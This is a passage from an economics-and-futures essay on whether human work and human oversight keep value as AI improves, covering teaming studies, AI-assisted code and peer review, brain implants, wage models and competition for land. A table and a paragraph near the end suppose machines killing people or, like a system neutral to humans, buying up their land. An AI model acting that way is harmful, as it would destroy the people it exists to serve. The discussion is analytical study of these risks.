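Experiments outside chess have found much the same pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

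The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying bird species, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. People who are good at a task seem to be better at judging when to trust the machine.

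These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they all used AI systems from before mid-2023. In over 95 per cent of cases, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. That is only one way to divide the work, and probably a poor one when the AI is more accurate than the person. Results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something, such as text, than for decisions, but those tasks made up only about a tenth of the sample.

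Newer studies often leave out the comparison that matters most here, between people using AI and AI working alone. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) asked 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. So AI could stand in for a colleague, but the experiment didn't test AI alone and therefore can't show how much the remaining person contributed.

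Figures from AI laboratories in 2026 show that people still step in often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that over half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both companies were measuring their own products, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

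How much human interventions slow the work depends on how long each one holds it up, not just on how many there are. If a six-hour task needs ten minutes of a person's time, Amdahl's law allows a speedup of up to 36 times from automating the rest. But if the system stops at six in the evening and nobody answers until nine the next morning, the task waits fifteen hours for those ten minutes of work. Keeping someone on call would avoid most of that delay while still involving a person.

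### Code review as a bottleneck

In most software companies, a programmer who wants to change shared code submits a "pull request", and a colleague reviews it before the change goes in. AI tools have made code much quicker to write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affected reviewers at one mid-sized company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to help double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

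Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Because developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each one's output with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, and that company-wide trends account for the rest of the increase. The company didn't assign the tools at random, was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so the researchers regard their figures as an upper bound on a typical firm's gain.

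Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. If every change had needed as much human attention as before, and reviewers had worked at their old pace, output could have grown only 1.5-fold too. The company got past that limit by letting the human step shrink:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
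| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests, so their total number rose sharply. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. These shares imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, only slightly more than the growth in reviewers. Careful reading therefore grew about as fast as the number of reviewers. Almost all the extra code was either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person.

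Pull requests labelled as written by AI also took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review than comparable ones by the same developers. Towards the end of the study, the company began approving some changes automatically, which shortened the wait.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. These measures are coarse, though, and would miss an unnoticed security hole or code that will be hard to maintain in five years. If such problems turn up later, the company may have to bring back some of the human review.

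This is good evidence for the second premise, since people did become the bottleneck once writing code took little effort. It also shows how quickly a firm can shrink the human step when it is free to do so, without a competitor first driving it out of business. However, people were still directing the AI tools. The gain from adopting the tools was also uneven, at 44 per cent in the newer parts of the code but only about 12 per cent in the older parts, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

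### Reviewers whom people want for other reasons

Science has a similar problem with peer review. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, points out that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. He expects that AI will eventually both write and review the papers. For now, he proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing, since its quality no longer separates good work from bad. That would keep people in the process by giving them less to read. Journals could also limit how many papers each author may submit, so the outcome he predicts is not inevitable.

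Whether AI can take over the reviewing also depends on whether it finds the same faults as people do. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. They judged that 81.8 per cent of the points only the AI reviewers raised were correct. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but made only 46.3 per cent of the human panel's specific criticisms. AI reviewers also repeated one another more than people did, with 20.9 per cent of their criticisms overlapping, compared with 3.4 per cent between two people.

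The study concludes that AI should add to a human panel, not replace it. But judging by its figures, a journal might replace one human reviewer with an AI and lose little variety, because an AI and a person overlapped by only 5.1 per cent. An editor short of time could reasonably take this as a reason to use fewer people on each panel.

AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, tried AI reviews for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9 per cent of survey respondents found them useful and 20.2 per cent did not. However, 49.4 per cent thought the AI had missed points that a person would probably have caught, and only 13.8 per cent said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. These are opinions, so they don't establish how many errors human or AI reviewers missed.

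Even a perfect AI reviewer might not satisfy everyone. People sometimes want human judgement because it makes a decision legitimate, which a machine cannot do by being faster or more accurate. A defendant may feel entitled to a verdict from other people, and voters may insist that their taxes be set by someone they can remove from office. In these cases, as in chess, human involvement is part of what people want.

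Such a preference can protect a human step for a long time if the institution has no rival or if the law binds all its rivals. Criminal courts, for example, don't compete for defendants. The protection is weaker when customers can go to a cheaper supplier abroad, and weaker still between armies, because an enemy has no reason to respect the other side's wish for human decisions. A human step can also remain formally in place without the human judgement people wanted from it, as when a judge signs whatever a program recommends.

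### Merging with machines

People may be slow partners mainly because they have to use keyboards and screens, and a direct connection to the brain might let them keep up. The hope for a close working partnership between people and computers goes back at least to *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He expected machines to outdo the brain eventually at most of its functions, but thought the partnership might last ten years or 500 and would be the most creative period in human history.

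The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). He predicted that implants would improve people's senses, memory and thinking in the 2020s, that microscopic robots in the bloodstream would later connect directly to the brain's circuits, and that people would merge with their technology before the end of the century. He asked what difference would then remain between a human brain "enhanced a millionfold by neural implants" and a machine built on the brain's design. His question casts doubt on whether merging would keep people competitive. If the implants do a million times as much as the brain, removing the brain would barely reduce capacity and might eliminate a delay.

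Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, has argued that people could avoid becoming irrelevant by merging with machines. He sees the main problem as bandwidth, because computers can send and receive data far faster than a person can type with two thumbs. An article in The Conversation about his proposal doubted that the brain would have a lasting role. People might at first supply judgement that machine-learning systems lack, but there may be less reason to include them as the systems improve. The article also notes that a tiny change to a picture can make a program mistake a person for a bicycle, and that people might not be fooled. The article doesn't present this as a lasting benefit of including people, but it could be one, because a partner who makes different mistakes is valuable even if they make more of them, provided the team can tell who is right.

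Implants in 2026 are far from what either man described. Neuralink said in January that 21 people had joined its trials, and participants with paralysis have used its device to move a cursor, type and play games. Nicholas Card and colleagues reported in 2024 that a man who had almost lost his speech to motor neurone disease could communicate through 256 implanted electrodes at about 32 words a minute, with 97.5 per cent of the words correct. This was an enormous improvement for him, but healthy people speak at around 150 words a minute, so the implant restored only part of an ability that most people already have.

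There is less evidence that implants can improve thinking. Kurzweil cited the chips that Theodore Berger, a biomedical engineer, was building to imitate clusters of neurons. In an experiment that Berger, Robert Hampson and others published in 2018, electrical stimulation improved memory by about 35 per cent in a small group of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. No company sells an implant that makes a healthy person remember more or think faster. With three years of the 2020s left, Kurzweil's forecast looks too early, though he may still be right about the century.

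In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave reasons to doubt that better implants would solve the problem. Surgery brings risks of infection and bleeding, which a paralysed patient may accept but a healthy person has little reason to take. A person can get most of the benefits without surgery by looking things up on a screen. The eyes already supply far more information than anyone can use. Making sense of that information is the slow part, and it involves almost the whole brain, so speeding it up would require replacing almost the whole brain. An artificial system that could do that work would not need to be inside a skull.

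His argument is convincing about speed, especially if deliberate thought runs at something like 10 bits a second, because a faster connection can't help someone who has nothing more to send. It is less convincing about convenience. An implant that saved a few seconds whenever someone looked up a fact could be worth having, just as phones were for people who already owned computers. Workers with implants might outcompete workers without them for years, but neither group would catch up with machines that don't depend on a human brain.

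### Whether competition would select cyborgs out

People who discuss the long-run future on LessWrong argue that cyborgs, which are part organism and part machine, would be evolutionarily unstable. Because the organic parts "underperform", competition would favour versions with fewer and fewer of them until they are "selected out". Some implant enthusiasts welcome this. They imagine the implant gradually taking over from the brain until the person can discard it, which raises the question of whether the same person would survive.

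A related argument appears in *on the possibility of impossibility of agi long term safety*, a summary of the philosopher Forrest Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets*. It divides everything people trade into physical labour, intellectual labour and reproduction, and claims that carbon-based life could offer silicon-based life nothing of value in any of them. Machines are already stronger, will process information faster, and don't need human bodies to reproduce. If that is right, the organic half of a cyborg would contribute nothing but still need food, oxygen and mild temperatures.

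Both arguments are too hasty, because competition is between whole systems, and a system can do well with a slow part if nothing better is available for that part's job. AI data centres, for example, use GPUs, chips with thousands of simple arithmetic units, alongside CPUs, general-purpose processors that perform far fewer operations a second. Engineers keep the CPUs because they are better at coordinating the work and following instructions that branch unpredictably. This matters because steps that cannot run side by side limit how fast the whole job can be done, a principle known as Amdahl's law.

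The example supports cyborgs only while the brain does some necessary job better or more cheaply than a machine could. Engineers also redesign CPUs every few years to keep up with the chips around them, and nobody can do that with a brain. Some other computer parts have been dropped altogether. In the 1980s many personal computers had a separate chip for arithmetic. In 1989 Intel built that function into its main processor. The separate chips still worked, but buyers no longer had a reason to pay for them, and they soon disappeared from new machines.

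The claim that cyborgs would be selected out is plausible under fairly demanding conditions. Machines would have to do everything the brain does for the system, including choosing its goals, at least as well and at lower cost. Versions without a brain would have to be legal, and the winners would have to be able to take customers or resources from everyone else. Where all these conditions hold, as they might between trading firms or armies, a preference for keeping the organic part would be a disadvantage and might not last. One reader of the Landry summary objected that it assumes such a world of competing machines and ignores the possibility of building machines that care about people.

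The cyborgs would also have to depend on winning, as a company does and a person with a secure income from property does not.

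## What human work would be worth if machines could do all of it

Most people own too little to live on, so they depend on their pay. If machines could do every job, their income would depend on what anyone would still pay them to do. Economists who study that situation usually assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do all the economically valuable work people do. Many of them expect that people could still find paid work, but they disagree about whether it would pay enough to live on (the wage threshold).

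### Comparative advantage and the wage

If a machine can translate 12 pages or mend 6 coats in an hour, and a person can translate 1 page or mend 2 coats, the person has a comparative advantage in mending. The machine's owner gives up 2 pages of translation for each coat the machine mends, while the person gives up only half a page.

Suppose a person and a machine each work for ten hours, split equally between translating pages and mending coats. Together they produce 65 pages and 40 coats. If the person only mends, they finish 20 coats. The machine can mend the other 20 in three hours and 20 minutes, then translate 80 pages in the time left. Specialising produces 15 extra pages from the same hours, which the two sides can share. This kind of gain is possible however fast the machine is, provided that its time is scarce and the two differ in how much translation they give up to mend a coat.

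In this example, the machine's rent also determines the person's wage. Because the machine still mends half the coats, a customer can always have it mend one more for the price of 2 translated pages, so the person can't charge more than that. If the machine costs $24 an hour to rent, a page costs $2, a coat costs $4 and the person earns $8 an hour. If the rent falls to $2.40, the person earns 80 cents an hour. Their comparative advantage hasn't changed, and they still earn more by mending than by translating, which would now bring in 20 cents an hour. Whether anyone can live on 80 cents an hour depends on the price of food and housing, not on comparative advantage. The essay *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that people can keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks while wages collapse and most of the gains go to the owners of capital.

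### The argument from scarce compute

The economist Noah Smith (2024) made the best-known optimistic argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He argued that people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything, because there will never be enough compute for every use. In his example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by handling a medical appointment or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor would produce $200 of value from the same appointment. Using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $1,000 of value, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient. Smith added that people in a society made extremely rich by AI might readily pay $2,000 for that appointment.

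Enough extra compute could undermine this argument, although Smith claimed that no amount would, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable things for AI to do. The price of compute depends on the best use left for the next unit of it, and owners fill the most valuable uses first. Once there is enough compute for all the engineering worth $2,000, the next unit goes to medicine. If the best use after that is worth $50, an AI appointment will cost about $50. Even if five human appointments did as much good as one with the AI, the human doctor could charge only about $10. A patient who needs just one appointment wouldn't choose the human doctor even if the visit were free, since the AI offers $1,000 worth of care for $50. Steve Newman made a similar objection in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, arguing that the simplifying assumptions behind the principle no longer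 hold when AI is strong enough.

Matthew Barnett made the pessimistic case in January 2025, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He agreed that people could always find a job if they accepted a low enough wage, but few would find that reassuring if the wage didn't buy enough food. He guessed a 1 in 3 chance that wages would fall below subsistence (the least a person needs to stay alive) within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He based these odds on judgement rather than a model, and he allowed for regulations that protect workers and for customers who prefer to hire people.

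The two men disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. When Smith republished his essay in 2026, he stressed that good jobs would survive only if something limited AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of chips or a legal cap on the land and energy data centres use. He thought a chip shortage was quite likely to last. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so energy can't be the main reason computing is expensive. But he accepted that if chips became easy to make, the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food.

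### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo works out what would set wages in the long run. Restrepo, an economist at Yale University who also advises the AI company Anthropic, assumes that machines can do any kind of work with enough compute, and that the stock of compute grows without limit. He counts the energy robots need for physical work as part of compute.

He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy needs more and more bottleneck work as it grows, and if the amount stayed fixed, its price would rise without limit. He thinks this group probably includes farming, energy production, science and national defence. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows, without becoming ever more expensive. He suggests crafts, hospitality and the courts as examples, and suspects that academic economics is another.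 "Bottleneck" here refers to a kind of work, whether people or machines do it, and not to the slowness of brains.

Machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose people did all the farming and machines did everything else. Machine output could grow a thousandfold while the harvest stayed the same. Food would then become so expensive that owners of compute could earn more by using some of it to farm. This is consistent with comparative advantage, because in David Ricardo's original theory of trade only one of the two countries has to specialise completely. A much larger country makes both goods and its costs set their prices, as with the machine that mended half the coats.

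Before AGI, people and machines need each other, so better machines often make workers more valuable. After machines have taken on all the bottleneck work, a worker is worth only the compute they save. Suppose a nurse does work that would otherwise need 5 units of compute. Hiring her frees those 5 units for other jobs, which has the same effect as building 5 more. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is

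Y = A × (Q + compute saved by all workers)

where Q is the stock of compute and A is the value of what one more unit produces. Compute and labour are now added together. In many standard models of today's economy they are multiplied, so that doubling the machines makes each worker produce more. In Restrepo's long run, doubling the machines adds to output and leaves what each worker contributes unchanged.

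In a competitive market a worker earns what they add to output, so the wage is

W = A × CEU

Compute-equivalent units (CEU) measure the compute needed to replicate a worker in the most demanding task they can do. Someone who can add up figures and look after toddlers won't earn much for adding, because a pocket calculator can do it. Their wage depends on how much compute it takes to look after toddlers.

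Suppose that 10^15 FLOP/s costs $2 an hour to rent. The highest wage then depends only on how hard the worker is to replicate:

| Compute needed to replicate the worker | Highest hourly wage |
|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | $2 |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | $20 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | $200 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | $2,000 |

Serious estimates of the brain's computing power cover this whole range, so we can't yet use the formula to predict whether people would be poor or rich. The wages in the table are also maximums. People may keep doing some supplementary work, but only because workers are so plentiful and low-paid that compute is more profitable elsewhere. If their pay rose to the amounts in the table, employers would automate their jobs too.

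Labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows. If ten workers each save 5 units of compute in an economy with 1,000 units, they earn 50/1,050 of all income, or 4.8 per cent. When the economy has 100,000 units, they earn the same wages but only 0.05 per cent of income. Restrepo cites an estimate that computers could eventually perform 10^54 operations a second. Eight billion people, each worth 10^18 operations a second, would then earn less than one part in 10^26 of all income. But he puts the world's present capacity at about 10^21, which could replace only a million people at 10^15 each. If someone invented AGI software tomorrow, compute would be extremely scarce and valuable, and human work could remain the larger part of the economy for some time.

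### Why total wages might not fall

Restrepo's most surprising result is that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. A thought experiment shows why. If one worker in a hundred moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people used to, those workers would produce as much per head as before. The rest of the economy would lose what they had been adding to it, which is what it paid them. If markets already get the most output from the available people and machines, the move can't increase total output, so these workers must have been earning at least what they could produce in the zone.

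A wage of $2 an hour need not contradict this, because a wage matters only relative to prices. If a small amount of compute can replace a worker, it can also make whatever that worker made, and those goods become very cheap. Somebody earning $2 an hour could then buy as much as before, or more.

The result is about total wages, so a lawyer could lose most of her income while a gardener gained. If compute limits automation, Restrepo expects total wages to rise smoothly, with a temporary fall for each group of workers as machines take over some of their tasks. If the limit is inventing the software, wages can drop suddenly. Workers who do the last task that machines can't do may earn a great deal, then lose this premium when someone automates it. The most extreme of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* is much milder, because it covers only the years to 2030. In that scenario,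 output ends up 32 per cent higher, pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been without AI, and pay in other jobs grows faster.

Commenting on the model in *Discussion*, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubted that workers would gain. They pointed out that the model starts from an economy with no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. They noted that wages have usually fallen when machines have taken over the most expert part of a job. They also doubted that workers would receive the full value of what they produce if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

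Thompson and colleagues also object that the model assumes doubling every input simply doubles its value to consumers, whereas people shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. They add that some people want to work for its own sake. Their most serious objection is that rare earth minerals and other materials could limit growth however much compute there is. They wrote that AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour to get Restrepo's results.

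### How fast machine work is getting cheaper

Both parts of the wage formula can fall. Cheaper chips lower the price of compute, and better software lowers the amount needed to replicate a worker. A wage limit of $200 an hour would drop to $2 in two years if the cost of doing a job by machine fell tenfold every year, or in about 55 years if it fell by 8 per cent a year.

Measured rates have come close to both of these. Thompson and colleagues report that the price of a given level of performance on ordinary processors fell by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. Those figures are old and leave out the specialised chips that AI uses. For language models, they attribute far more of the progress to software than to hardware. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute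 would have, and more efficient hardware contributed another factor of 45. Together these made a given result about a million times cheaper to reach in nine years, or between four and five times cheaper each year.

Estimates of how fast the price of running finished AI systems is falling are higher still, but they vary widely. In March 2025 researchers at Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Later that year, Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that it had fallen 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The price of reaching a fixed score is also a poor guide to what employers pay, because they often want the newest system, and newer systems tend to do more computing on each task. On one test of reasoning, the amount spent per task had grown more than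 a thousandfold by August 2025.

Cheaper computing doesn't always make it worth replacing someone. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for some of them for decades, even if costs halved every year, partly because building a system for a small employer is expensive. In its example, bakers spend about 6 per cent of their time checking the quality of food. For a bakery with five bakers, that time is worth about $14,000 a year, far less than a vision system would cost. The study priced systems built for a single purpose. A general system that any bakery could rent would avoid much of the cost, so I expect the finding to weaken as such systems improve.

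### Competition for land and energy

A worker whose pay falls a hundredfold loses nothing if everything they buy also becomes a hundred times cheaper. Machines might make clothes, medicines and films that cheap. But food and housing need land, which can't be mass-produced, and machines need land and energy too. Restrepo acknowledges that his result about total wages assumes that compute and labour are the only scarce inputs. If land is also scarce, people in the zone without AGI have to outbid the owners of machines for their fields. In Benzell and Fradkin's podcast *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economist Seth Benzell made the same point, that people who want to break away and live off the forest will find that a powerful AI has already used the wood.

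Barnett uses a standard formula to show what fixed land does to wages. With illustrative exponents, it is

Y = B × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × T^0.1

where Y is output, B the level of technology, L labour (human or machine), K capital such as factories and roads, and T land. The wage is proportional to output per unit of labour. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold and land stays fixed, output grows only about 500-fold, so the wage halves. If they grow a millionfold, it falls to a quarter. These falls are modest, and a fourfold improvement in technology would cancel the larger one. But the formula fixes landowners' share of income at a tenth. If machines can't easily make do with less land, that share will rise as they multiply, and wages will fall faster.

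Barnett expects technology to hold wages up for many years, but not forever. If productivity grew by 1 per cent a year, it would multiply by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to think that improvement must slow down eventually, but it doesn't help predict when. His estimate of a 1 in 3 chance of a collapse within 20 years therefore needs other support, such as his argument that AGI systems could multiply much faster than the railways and factories they would work with.

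The idea goes back to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until most people have barely enough to eat. In his account, wages had a floor because when they fell below subsistence, people died, labour became scarce and wages recovered. Barnett points out that AGI would remove this floor. Machines would keep multiplying as long as a wage covered their running costs, even if it couldn't feed a person. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2018) discusses a "Malthusian destiny" that could follow machines of superhuman intelligence, and how to save humanity from it. Korinek's talk *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) treats people and artificial agents as two populations in a "Malthusian race".

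In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) had described such a race among uploads, which he later called emulations, or "ems". He imagined an uploaded contract lawyer deciding whether to let someone copy her. If she expects the copy to earn enough for its life to be worth living, she may agree, even if the copy has to borrow to buy its hardware. Most uploads might refuse, but copies of the few who agree can supply the whole market, so lawyers' pay falls to nearly the lowest amount that any competent upload will work for.

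Hanson later told Gizmodo that an em's wage would fall to the cost of its hardware, plus its share of the cost of training, plus whatever extra it takes to get two good ems to compete for the job. If the hardware costs $1 an hour and a $1 million training course serves 1,000 copies that each work for 10,000 hours, training adds only 10 cents an hour, and a human lawyer has to compete with an em charging little more than $1.10. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) summarised for a mailing list a growth model in which wages could fall as fast as computer prices. He still expected total wealth to rise, and he preferred taxing uploads to delaying them.

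Hanson thought that billions of uploads could live in one high-rise building if it had enough power and cooling, so they would compete mostly for land that supplies energy. In round numbers, the world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland for 8 billion people, or 0.2 hectares each. In a sunny place, solar panels on a plot of that size might supply an average of 20 kilowatts, day and night. In this illustration, each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and uses 1 kilowatt, including cooling.

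| Use of 0.2 hectares | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Wheat, at 3.5 tonnes a hectare | Food for about three people |
| Solar power for chips | 20 chips running day and night |
| Machine work, if replicating a person takes 10^15 FLOP/s | About 84 full-time jobs |
| Machine work, if replicating a person takes 10^17 FLOP/s | Less than one full-time job |

The number of jobs accounts for chips working all 168 hours of the week, while a person works about 40. On the lower estimate of what it takes to replicate a person, land used to run machines would support far more work than land used to feed people. On the higher estimate, the two uses would support about the same amount of work, though better chips would soon give machines the advantage.

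Solar power already brings in more money per hectare than wheat in many places, yet panels have not taken over farmland. Covering all the world's cropland with them would produce about 40 times as much electricity as the world now generates, far more than anyone wants to buy. Panels also work in deserts, where wheat doesn't grow. So machines' demand for land alone is unlikely to price people out of food until electricity use has grown many times over. But forty-fold growth takes fewer than six doublings, and local shortages could come much sooner. Smith gives the example of the Colorado River, where farm businesses take most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short.

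Restrepo also replies that AGI would help people find more land and energy, and that even if it didn't, wages and rents combined would still rise, because people own the land as well as their labour. This is true of people as a group, but someone who rents a flat and owns no land would pay the higher rents without receiving any, and could be worse off. Owners of shares could gain even as their wages collapsed, which is why Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to be better off after full automation.

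### What happened to horses

Horses show that machines can increase demand for a population's labour for decades and then eliminate most of it. For most of the nineteenth century, railways increased the demand for horses because goods arriving at stations had to be carried the rest of the way. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900. It peaked at around 26 million in the 1910s, then fell to about 3 million by 1960, once cars, lorries and tractors could do the whole job.

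Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things even as they lost their work. The economic historian Gregory Clark remarked in 2007 that every horse could always have kept its job at some wage, but that this wage no longer covered its feed. Smith adds that feed was not the main problem, since calories became cheaper. Horses also used valuable city land for stables and took up their owners' time, both of which had become worth more in other uses. The case is therefore a small example of competition for scarce resources.

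Unlike horses, people can learn new trades. This has protected them from earlier machines, but it helps much less against machines that can learn the same trades. A more important difference is that people own property, vote and buy most of what the economy produces, whereas the number of horses fell largely because their owners stopped breeding them. The comparison with horses is therefore a good reason to worry about wages, but weak evidence about whether people would survive.

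Horse numbers have partly recovered. An industry survey in 2023 counted about 6.7 million in the United States, and people keep most of them for pleasure. *On comparative advantage and AGI* uses this to argue that there may always be some work that people want other people to do, but that no law of economics ensures there will be enough of it for everyone who wants a job, or that it will pay well.

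### Keeping a job at lower pay

Wages can fall even if nobody loses a job. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) shows this with a model economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at both tasks but help others to work together. Coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers the reverse. The measure of a firm's skill penalises weaknesses, so a coder or writer working alone scores only 1.8, while a firm with equal numbers of each scores 5.

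The researchers then add an AI that is about as capable as the average person working alone. Firms can run any number of copies at a cost of 1 unit each. Every copy has the same weaknesses, so teams of people with different strengths still do better, and all fourteen people keep their jobs. But the copies produce so much that the price of everyone's output falls. Pay drops from 4.15 to 2.90 for coders and writers, and from 2.41 to 1.30 for coordinators. When the AI is better than everyone at both tasks, pay drops to 0.39 for coders and writers and 0.48 for coordinators.

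People in the model keep working for so little because their best alternative to a job is worth only 0.25. In another version, the alternative is worth 1 and the AI gradually gets better at coordinating. At a certain point, firms made up entirely of AI become cheaper than firms made up of people, and all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs at once. If the alternative stands for what a person needs to live on, that point is the wage threshold. Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, stress that their scenarios aren't forecasts and that they invented the numbers for illustration, so the sizes of the falls don't predict what would happen to real wages. The model does show that low unemployment would be poor evidence that workers were doing well.

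### Work that people want a human to do

All of these wages depend on customers not caring who does the work. Restrepo defends that assumption even for therapy and medicine, where a "human touch" seems to matter. He argues that enough compute could make up for whatever a machine lacks, and asks whether anyone would refuse a sick child a far better doctor because it was a machine. The argument is convincing for medicine, where people mainly want to get well, but less so for sport. Thompson and colleagues reply that people watch athletes for human struggle and achievement, which no amount of compute can supply. Human chess has survived for the same reason.

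In some cases a rule requires a human, and whoever makes the rule can keep or drop that requirement. Benzell's example is a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. A machine can't belong to that family, so it can't earn the money. His co-host Andrey Fradkin could easily imagine a virtual priest, but Benzell answered that a human rabbi would decide whether the payment counted.

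Even a small demand of this kind could support high wages in a rich economy. Wages now make up roughly 60 per cent of income. If the economy grew 100-fold and people spent just 5 per cent of their income on work that only humans could do, total wages would be more than eight times what they are today, even though labour's share of income would have fallen to 5 per cent. Benzell and Fradkin expect something like this. Benzell gave a 70 per cent chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI than they are now, and Fradkin suggested 80 per cent. Their odds are nearly the reverse of Barnett's, although both sides accept that labour's share will probably shrink a great deal. They differ largely because they disagree about how much people will go on paying for human work and how soon land and energy will run short.

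The calculation also assumes that spending on human work grows with the economy and reaches most workers. If a few owners of compute received nearly all the income, they might not want many people's services. A thousand wealthy households could hire musicians every night and still employ only a few thousand musicians.

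## Whether people who cannot compete would be discarded, displaced or kept

A musician nobody hires could still live on shares, a pension or help from relatives, so premise 5 makes an exception for people who have some form of protection. Writers on the long-run future disagree mostly about whether property, law, votes or the self-interest of powerful people would still protect humans if machines did everything better.

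### Four places for people in a world of better machines

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) lists four possible outcomes for people once machines are far more intelligent than they are: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolated people would survive but have almost no contact with the machines, perhaps because one group had moved into a virtual world. Inferior people would share a world with the machines, but in a lower position. Integrated people would become superintelligent themselves through enhancement or uploading, which raises the question of whether they would still be the same people.

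Chalmers preferred integration. He thought isolation would blind people to progress elsewhere. He suspected that living as the machines' inferiors might not work, because the machines would be so much faster, and that it would make people's lives less significant.

His list is one of outcomes, and more than one route can lead to the same outcome.

| Route | What happens | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
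| Deliberate killing | Machines, or people who control them, kill those in their way | Extinction |
| Being outbid | Others pay more for land, energy and materials than people can | Extinction, or isolation on whatever land is left |
| Loss of political power | People keep an income but no longer decide anything important | Inferiority |
| Support as pensioners or wards | Machines or their owners pay for people's upkeep | Inferiority, perhaps in great comfort |
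| Falling birth rates | People have too few children to replace themselves | Extinction over centuries, without violence |
| Conversion | People enhance or upload themselves | Integration |

A powerful system could cause human extinction without being hostile to people. Chalmers gave the example of a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and argued that people could not expect to survive it in the long run. Such a system might kill people for their land or buy the land from them. The difference matters for designing safeguards, because a law against murder would not prevent the system from buying the land.

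Falling birth rates could shrink the human population even if no machine tried to displace people. Women worldwide now have about 2.2 children each, slightly more than the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population level where few children die. If the average settled at 1.4, each generation would be two-thirds the size of the last, and the population would fall from eight billion to under a million in 23 generations, or roughly 700 years. At South Korea's recent rate of about 0.75, the same fall would take about 270 years. Artificial companions could push the rate down further if many people preferred them to human partners.

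But some groups have many more children than average. The Amish population of North America, now about 400,000, doubles roughly every twenty years. At that rate it would exceed four billion in 270 years. No group is likely to keep growing so fast for so long, but groups that want large families make up more of each new generation, so low birth rates alone are unlikely to cause extinction.

### Living on the returns from capital

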